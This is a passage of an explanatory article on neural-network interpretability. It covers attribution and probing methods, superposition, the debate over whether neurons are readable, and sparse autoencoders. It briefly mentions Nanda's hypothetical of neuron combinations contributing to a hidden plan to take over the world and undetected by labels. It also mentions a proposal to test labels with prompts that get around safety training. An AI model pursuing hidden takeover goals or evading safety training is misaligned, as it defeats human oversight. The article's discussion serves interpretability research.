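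### Which training examples mattered

A prediction also depends on the data the network learned from. The direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it and train the network again, but with a million examples this would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. They asked how the trained weights, and therefore the loss on a test case, would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

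influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to all the weights, and ∇L(test) is the same gradient for the test case. H is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. A negative influence means that counting the example more heavily in training would improve the prediction.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which it outputs as its prediction every time, and is trained on the values 1, 2 and 6. With squared error as the loss, the best weight is their average, 3. The influence function estimates that removing the 6 would lower the weight by (6 − 3)/3 = 1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimate is accurate for small changes in how much an example counts, but removing one of three examples is a large change. With thousands of examples, the error would be negligible.

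The method has bigger problems with deep networks. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a well-defined lowest point of the loss, which isn't usually true of large networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy varied with the architecture, the test case and whether training had penalized large weights.

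Even so, Grosse and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic found an approximation that let them apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training texts were more often related to the test case by theme and less often just by shared wording. They also found that a text lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order. Such estimates are hard to check directly, because that would mean retraining a model of this size without the text.

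Barez and colleagues review several alternatives that researchers had by 2026. Some estimate the training data's influence from networks trained on different parts of it, and others follow the gradients during training. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. None of these methods explains what happens inside the network, so Barez and colleagues don't count them as tools for mechanistic analysis. However, researchers increasingly analyse the internals to guess where a behaviour came from, then check the guess against the training data.

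### What makes a neuron respond

Researchers can use feature visualization to find out what a neuron detects. A program starts with an image of random noise, computes how the neuron's activation changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase that activation while keeping the network's weights fixed. After many steps, the image may show something recognizable, such as the curves that helped Olah's team interpret circuits in InceptionV1 by hand.

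The method's main weakness is that a neuron's strongest stimulus doesn't show what else activates the neuron. In the small network, suppose each input can be anything from 0 to 1, and the program starts at (0.6, 0.6). For h2, the gradient is 1 for each input, so the program raises both inputs until it reaches (1, 1). This fits the description of h2 as the neuron for "both on". But the program also ends at (1, 1) for h1, which is active even when only one input is on.

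Räuker and colleagues saw an advantage in these images not depending on any particular dataset. But they also cited a study in which real images that strongly activate a neuron could help people predict its responses better than synthetic ones. The method is awkward for language models because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. Researchers mostly collect the texts that activate a neuron or feature most instead, and now often have a language model write the description.

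Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons automatically. It needs a large set of images in which people have marked where concepts such as "dog", "striped" or "sky" appear. For each neuron, a program finds the image areas where the neuron is strongly active and compares them with the marked areas. The score for a concept is the number of pixels where both the neuron and the concept are present, divided by the number where at least one of them is. The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score.

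When the dataset is the small network's four inputs, h2 is active only on (1, 1) and gets a perfect score for "both on". h1 is active on three of the four and gets a perfect score for "at least one on". This label is true but incomplete, because h1 is twice as active when both are on as when only one is, and the network uses that difference to get the right answer. Network dissection discards the difference because it treats each neuron as either active or inactive.

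Räuker and colleagues noted that methods that match neurons to labeled concepts are limited by the diversity of the images and the quality of the labels. Later versions described neurons with logical combinations of labels, such as "water and not blue", or with whole sentences, and researchers used these versions to find biases in networks. A high score shows that a neuron tends to be active when a concept is present, but does not show whether the network uses the neuron to recognize the concept.

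### What a layer contains, and what it uses

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations of a whole layer. Researchers train it on activations recorded while the network runs on many inputs. For example, a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb from a language model's activations at that word. The classifier is usually linear, so it learns a direction in the activations. In the small network, a probe for "exactly one on" could learn h1 − 2·h2. No probe on these two neurons could learn which of the inputs is on, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations.

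If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. With output weights of 0 and 1 instead of 1 and −2, the small network computes "both on" and ignores h1, yet a probe can still read "at least one on" from h1 without error.

A successful probe may also have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which label belongs to which word. If a probe scores 95% at telling nouns from verbs, that is weak evidence that the network encodes the distinction when the same kind of probe scores 90% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang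 called the difference between the two scores selectivity, and they found that it was too low for popular probes of the language model ELMo.

Barez and colleagues say probes are still among the most widely used tools in the field, but they reserve the word "mechanistic" for methods that also intervene on the network and support causal claims. Some researchers have added interventions to probing. In amnesic probing, for example, they remove the information the probe found and check whether the network's behaviour changes.

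Ablation is the most direct intervention. Researchers set a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer to zero, or to its average value, and see how the output changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly detects dogs. If it is the only neuron that does, the classifier should get worse at recognizing dogs without it. Unlike a probe, this test can show that the network depends on a component.

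The result of an ablation can be hard to interpret. If we set h1 to zero on the input (1, 1), the small network returns −2, which it does not return on any of its four inputs. The ablation has put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. Setting h1 to its average value, 1, gives −1, which is also not a normal output. In large networks, other components may also compensate for the missing one (the hydra effect), so a component can look unimportant even though the network normally relies on it. Räuker and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to remove neurons in many combinations and average their effects, as SHAP does with inputs.

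In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. For the input (1, 0), the small network has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and returns 1. For (1, 1), it has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 and returns 0. If we copy only h2 from the second run into the first, the output becomes −1, and if we copy only h1, it becomes 2. It becomes 0 only if we copy both. Each neuron therefore affects the output, but neither alone accounts for the difference between the two outputs.

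In a language model, the two inputs might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If replacing one residual stream vector from the first text with the corresponding vector from the second makes "Rome" more likely, the replacement vector carries information distinguishing the two countries. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position to map where the information travels, which takes about 1,000 runs for a 20-token text and a 50-layer model.

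A faster version of patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Like gradient saliency, this estimate may be far off wherever the function is nonlinear. Even an exact result, from running the patch itself, applies only to the two chosen inputs, and a patch can sometimes affect the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Patching and ablation are nevertheless standard ways to test causal claims in circuit research today.

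The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, shows how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer. The model's final step turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, showing which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. For instance, the correct token may become the top candidate halfway through the model, with later layers only raising its probability.

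The final step can only read information in the form the last layer produces. Earlier layers may represent the same information differently, in which case the lens produces meaningless words. A later version, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer. It gives better results, but as with a probe, the translation may find information that the model doesn't use in that way. Researchers still use both lenses, mostly to see quickly in which layers a prediction forms.

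### Claims and failures, method by method

| Method | Claim it can support | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | How a slight change to an input would change the output | Gives zero where the function is flat; some variants hardly depend on the weights |
| Integrated gradients | How much each input contributed to the difference from a baseline | Depends on the baseline; zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect |
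| LIME | Which inputs matter in a linear approximation around one example | Depends on how the program alters the input; fails where the approximation is poor |
| SHAP | The average effect of switching a feature from its baseline to its actual value | Opposite effects can cancel out; may test unnatural combinations |
| Influence functions | Which training examples would change a prediction if they counted slightly more | Often inaccurate for deep networks; hard to check for large ones |
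| Feature visualization | What kind of input strongly activates a neuron | Neurons with different roles can have the same strongest stimulus |
| Network dissection | Which labelled concept best matches a neuron's activity | Misses unlabelled concepts and differences in strength |
| Probe | Whether the activations contain a property | The network may not use the property; the probe may have learned the task itself |
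| Ablation | Whether the output depends on a component | Can create unnatural states; other components may compensate |
| Activation patching | Whether an activation helps cause the difference between two runs | Applies only to the chosen inputs; may act by an unusual route |
| Logit lens | Which token the model would predict if later layers added nothing | Often gives meaningless words in early layers |

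## Why does one neuron respond to apparently unrelated things?

The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, in one of the later layers. Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle feature shared by cats and cars because the images they had optimized to activate the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, and Anthropic (2023) cited it first when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The problem seemed to be worse in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

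If most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, nobody can explain a network by working out what each neuron means and then reading the weights between them. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations in terms of directions that are easier to interpret. The need for this step depends on why the neurons looked mixed, which researchers have been debating again since October 2026.

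### More features than neurons

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this would be useful. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and many would be details such as a dog's face. Combinations of activations can represent more concepts. With two neurons, activations of 0.5 and 0 might mean "dog", while 1 and 0.5 mean "apple".

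The disadvantage is that concepts sharing neurons can be confused with each other. Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using a network small enough to analyze completely. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is the direction representing one feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap (dot product) between the directions for features i and j, so it measures how much feature j leaks into the output for feature i. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that Elhage and colleagues marked as more important.

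The result depends on sparsity, which here means how often a feature is zero. In an example with five features and two dimensions, when the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

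### How the pentagon works, and when it fails

Suppose the five directions have length 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. ReLU removes the negative leaks by itself, and a bias of −0.31 on each output cancels the positive ones.

If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0. The other two get −0.81 − 0.31 = −1.12, which ReLU turns into 0. So only the correct feature has a nonzero output, though it is weaker than the input. Making the directions about 1.2 times as long and changing the bias to −0.45 would raise that output to 1.

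The network can give wrong outputs when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are on, each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, is off, but its output is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31.

| Features that are on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
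| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsity matters because it determines how often features coincide. If each of the five is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in 81% of cases. If each is on 1% of the time, this happens in only 0.1% of cases. In the second case, a network that leaves out three of the five features will be wrong about 3% of the time, so storing all five works much better, even though they occasionally coincide.

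Overlaps are also much smaller in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a network could store far more than 1,000 features there, as long as only a few are active at once.

The two hidden units of the pentagon are polysemantic. If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first unit's activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. These units are plain sums without a ReLU, so they are more like coordinates of the residual stream than neurons in a feedforward layer. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden units. Its neurons tended to represent single features when features were common and several when features were rare.

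The toy model shows that superposition can be useful to a network. It can't show how often real networks use superposition, because Elhage and colleagues chose the model's features and made them independent, and nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

A network may have enough dimensions for all its features but store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose neuron A computes "cat plus car" and neuron B computes "cat minus car". Both respond to more than one thing, but half their sum gives "cat" and half their difference gives "car", with no interference. This works well in the residual stream, where nothing favors one set of axes over another. It works less well for neurons with a ReLU, which sets negative values to 0. When only a car is present, B's value changes from −1 to 0, and the same formulas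 give 0.5 for both "cat" and "car". A rotated basis is therefore a better explanation for residual stream coordinates that mix features than for a neuron like 4e:55.

A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that, because the starting weights are random, two features may happen to start out strongest on the same neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap. They called this incidental polysemanticity, and it can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. For example, if 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs will share one, even though about 900 neurons remain free.

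Some features may also not be single directions. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle is a more natural description than seven separate features, because only one day is normally meant at a time and neighbouring days are related. Someone who expected one direction per day might mistake the seven overlapping directions in the plane for seven features in superposition, like the pentagon. If the circle is the feature, a neuron could respond to several days because its activation would depend on the position on the circle.

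The training rule may also matter. Backpropagation adjusts every layer to reduce one final error, so it does not directly push a neuron to represent a single thing. In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer has its own objective and no error signal travels backwards through the network. If two networks of the same size learned from the same data and only the one trained by backpropagation had mixed neurons, a shortage of neurons could not be the whole explanation. Hinton tested the algorithm on small image tasks, and a comparison at that scale would be weak evidence about large language models.

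### Labelling neurons automatically

Inspecting a few memorable neurons could not settle the question, and large models have too many neurons for people to check by hand. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work. They gave GPT-4 short texts that strongly activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, along with the activation at each token, and prompted it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the description alone. The description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

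For example, someone given only the label "at least one on" for neuron h1 in the hand-built network might predict activations of 0, 1, 1 and 1 on the four inputs. The actual activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 0.82, a good score for an incomplete label.

Few neurons in GPT-2 XL did this well. Out of 307,200, about 1.7% had a description that scored above 0.7, which means it explained roughly half the variation in activation. These scores came from a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, which gives higher scores than random texts alone. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning, but it could also mean that GPT-4 had written a poor description or made poor predictions from a good one. Many people nevertheless took the result as further evidence that neurons are unreadable.

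### The V-shaped neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on that project and co-written the 2020 paper that introduced 4e:55, argued that the field had misread its evidence. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works. He presents it as a working hypothesis and claims that a network's own neurons are mostly readable, so researchers can study them without first untangling anything.

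According to the essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata returned to the old grid of cat and car images, spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common, and concluded that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that different objects share.

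These examples are better evidence than the cats and cars alone, since Cammarata could have guessed the V shape from those images because he was looking for a connection. It is less obvious how a V shape would account for the cat legs, or for the whiskers and shiny metal in the optimized images. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he now says the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. That claim is weaker than calling the neuron simply a V detector.

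The 2020 paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. The team thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons and, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this type.

He blames most of the apparent disorder in InceptionV1's last layers on the network's architecture and on weak tools. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things. If others confirm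 this, it seriously weakens superposition as an explanation of this network, because under superposition, having too few neurons should lead more of them to combine unrelated things.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated.

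Some of the apparently unrelated things a neuron responds to turn out to be related. Mowshowitz quotes an example from a frontier model, where a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also turned up "pr". Another neuron responds to the Titanic and seemed to have some unrelated functions. Often it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

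If a neuron has branched out from one meaning, a researcher has some idea where to look for the rest, though the neuron may still need a long description. In superposition, where a network packs features together merely because they rarely occur at the same time, a researcher can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from knowing one of them.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% do not compare

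The essay's figures spread widely, often as a story of rapid progress from 1.7% to 90%. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good, points out that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This is the fairest comparison available with the 2023 study, which used the same model, and the sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the two studies measured different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which an automatic description predicted activations accurately. The 70% is a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning, made with much better AI tools. A neuron for the Titanic could count towards the 70% but not the 1.7% if its description doesn't also predict how strongly it responds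 to steam engines.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Each neuron in such models passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Counting poles instead of neurons affects the percentages, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron.

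The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count in the audit. The Titanic neuron's weak activations include stories about other voyages and technologies of the time. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He says that the percentages vary with such thresholds and with what counts as "one thing", and that he included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

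Together, the figures suggest that the 2023 result greatly understated how many neurons people can make sense of. They don't show how much of the improvement came from better tools, from newer models or from a looser standard.

### What Nanda and others objected to

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In the case of the "do it yourself" neuron, Cammarata can trace its history and see one expanding concept, but a researcher who labelled it "iy" would still be surprised by some of its activations.

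Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they can't easily guarantee that they have found everything it does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels for the two neurons wouldn't reveal this. According to Head Topics, Nanda also argues that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect into circuits.

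*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could label most neurons without being able to explain what billions of weights do with them.

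### What the companion paper measured

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feedforward layers. They asked what computation a neuron performs, rather than whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. To find out, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases in which it activates into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

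The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a model used a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This was fairly easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

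This is better evidence than the essay's audit because a vague description would fail the second and third tests. But it mainly concerns strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They argue that weak activations matter little, because setting the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That average can hide larger losses on rare inputs, which are the ones Nanda is concerned about.

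inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this measurement on 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. But the number of neurons they needed increased. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire test had also left one part of the model, the shared expert that processes every token, untouched. Counting that part, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

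This suggests that a large model's predictions wouldn't be easy to follow even if its neurons were readable. It doesn't show whether individual neurons have clear meanings, and inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about following predictions, since it found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

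### Looking at what a neuron adds

A neuron in a feedforward layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A neuron with many unrelated triggers could therefore have one consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons by their effects on the residual stream.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

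This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it counts cases rather than neurons and concerns two concepts at the same moment. In a network in superposition, two overlapping features would not normally be used together anyway. But the example shows that describing a neuron only by its inputs can make it look more arbitrary than it is.

### Evidence that would decide

Training the same network several times from different random weights would help test why its neurons combine features. If neurons combine features because the features are related, similar combinations should appear in most runs. If the combinations are arbitrary, whether from superposition or from accidents at the start of training, they should mostly differ between runs. Varying the number of neurons could then help separate superposition from accident. Adding neurons should largely eliminate combinations caused by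 having too few, but accidental combinations would decline more gradually and persist even with neurons to spare.

Cammarata's retrained image networks are a start, but the people who judge the neurons shouldn't know which network they come from. People also find patterns easily, so the test needs a control. Raters could look at a set of images that activate one real neuron and a set that mixes images from two different neurons, without being told which is which. If they find a convincing common theme in both sets, a theme like the V shape is weak evidence about what a neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which addresses a similar concern.

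Superposition also predicts a kind of error that the other explanations don't. In the pentagon, two features that rarely occur together can mask each other when both are present, and make an absent third feature seem present. Researchers could look for this in language models by finding two features that share neurons, writing texts that contain both, and checking whether later layers respond as if a particular third feature were present. Many such errors where the overlaps predict them would be strong evidence for superposition, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, since a network may have learned to keep interference low.

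Labels also need testing on unusual texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and suggests trying gibberish, random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The post proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does. The label "Titanic" on a neuron that fires on a text about the Titanic doesn't meet this standard.

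## Can a layer's activity be separated into readable features?

Even if most neurons have clear meanings, a layer may contain features that don't correspond to any single neuron. In 2022, nobody had a reliable way to find such features in a language model without choosing in advance which concepts to look for. In 2023, two groups found some using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in 2024 researchers extracted millions from a commercial model. SAEs then did worse than much simpler methods on several practical tasks, which lowered expectations.

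### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of one layer of a larger network. It converts the layer's activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define the first step, the encoder, as

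f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a table of weights with one row for each feature, and b_d and b_e are biases. The second step, the decoder, adds up one direction for each active feature, scaled by its activation:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on all have length 1, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimize the average of

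‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by λ, that encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. If the directions could have any length, the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving all its activations and doubling all its directions, without making the activations sparser.

We can test the SAE on the pentagon from the toy model, which stores five features as five directions in two dimensions. Suppose the dictionary contains the right directions, the encoder uses them as its weights, b_d is zero, and b_e is −0.31 for every feature. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the SAE receives two numbers and outputs f = (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0), which correctly identifies feature 1 as the only active feature.

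Two numbers are not normally enough to work out five unknown ones, but they are enough here because four of the five are zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that a sparse description is the natural one to look for in a layer that uses superposition, because superposition depends on sparsity. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder that resembles one of the model's own feedforward layers, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

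The penalty also makes activations too small. For a single active feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up in 2024, avoid this by dropping the penalty. They compute a score for every feature, keep the k largest and set the rest to zero. In the pentagon, with all biases at zero, the scores when only feature 1 is active are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the first and reconstructs the input exactly. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as common values of k for language models. Batch TopK fixes the total number of active features across many tokens, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set scores below it to zero.

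### How sparsity can mislead

Suppose a layer has one feature for German text and another for questions, stored as directions of length 1 at right angles. On a German question, both have strength 1. A dictionary with these two directions needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single direction halfway between them can produce the same vector with one activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors an SAE that learns "German question" as one feature, even if the network treats the two properties separately.

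If the dictionary had only the merged direction, it would reconstruct German statements badly, with a squared error of at least 0.5. But a larger dictionary can hold all three directions, using the merged one for German questions and the other two for everything else. TopK doesn't remove the incentive to merge, because the merged feature uses one of the k places instead of two.

The same arithmetic explains feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off on some inputs where it should be on, because a more specific feature already includes its information. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a "starts with S" feature is inactive on the word "short" while a feature for "short" is active. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE loses nothing by including part of the "starts with S" direction in its direction for "short", and the penalty then applies to one activation instead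 of two. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss this word, and perhaps many others. A linear probe for "starts with S" can reveal the error, because it still responds to "short".

Feature splitting occurs when a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "bank" that splits into clearer features for "investment bank" and "river bank". Other splits are less helpful. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault, since a network might actually make such fine distinctions. But a large enough dictionary could assign a separate feature to every example, which would be uninformative.

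### From 512 neurons to commercial models

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic turned to SAEs after failing to train language models without mixed neurons. They had forced the activations to be sparse, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several things. Training favors mixed neurons because they can give a lower loss. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and four equally likely situations are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the model can predict that word perfectly, but in the other three it can do no better than give each remaining word a probability of 1/3, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model can always narrow the options to two words and give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69.

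"Towards Monosemanticity" applied SAEs to a model with a single transformer block and a feedforward layer of 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One author rated features and neurons for readability without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if the rater sees only its strongest examples. A score above 8 meant that a feature or neuron was quite readable. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't even guess what it might represent.

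One feature responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE learns only from the layer's activations, not the model's output, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

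Cunningham and colleagues had released similar results shortly before. They presented one feature as an example of a clear meaning, and it is clear in the sense that only apostrophes activate it. But it is not active on all apostrophes, and other features cover those in words like "I'll" or "don't". Someone relying on the label "apostrophe" would therefore expect activity where there is none.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs would work on large models. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this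 feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Closer testing supported the interpretation that one feature represented errors in code, not just unusual spelling. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responded to other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. Raising its activity made the model produce an error message for correct code. Lowering it on code with a real bug made the model predict what the code would have printed without the bug.

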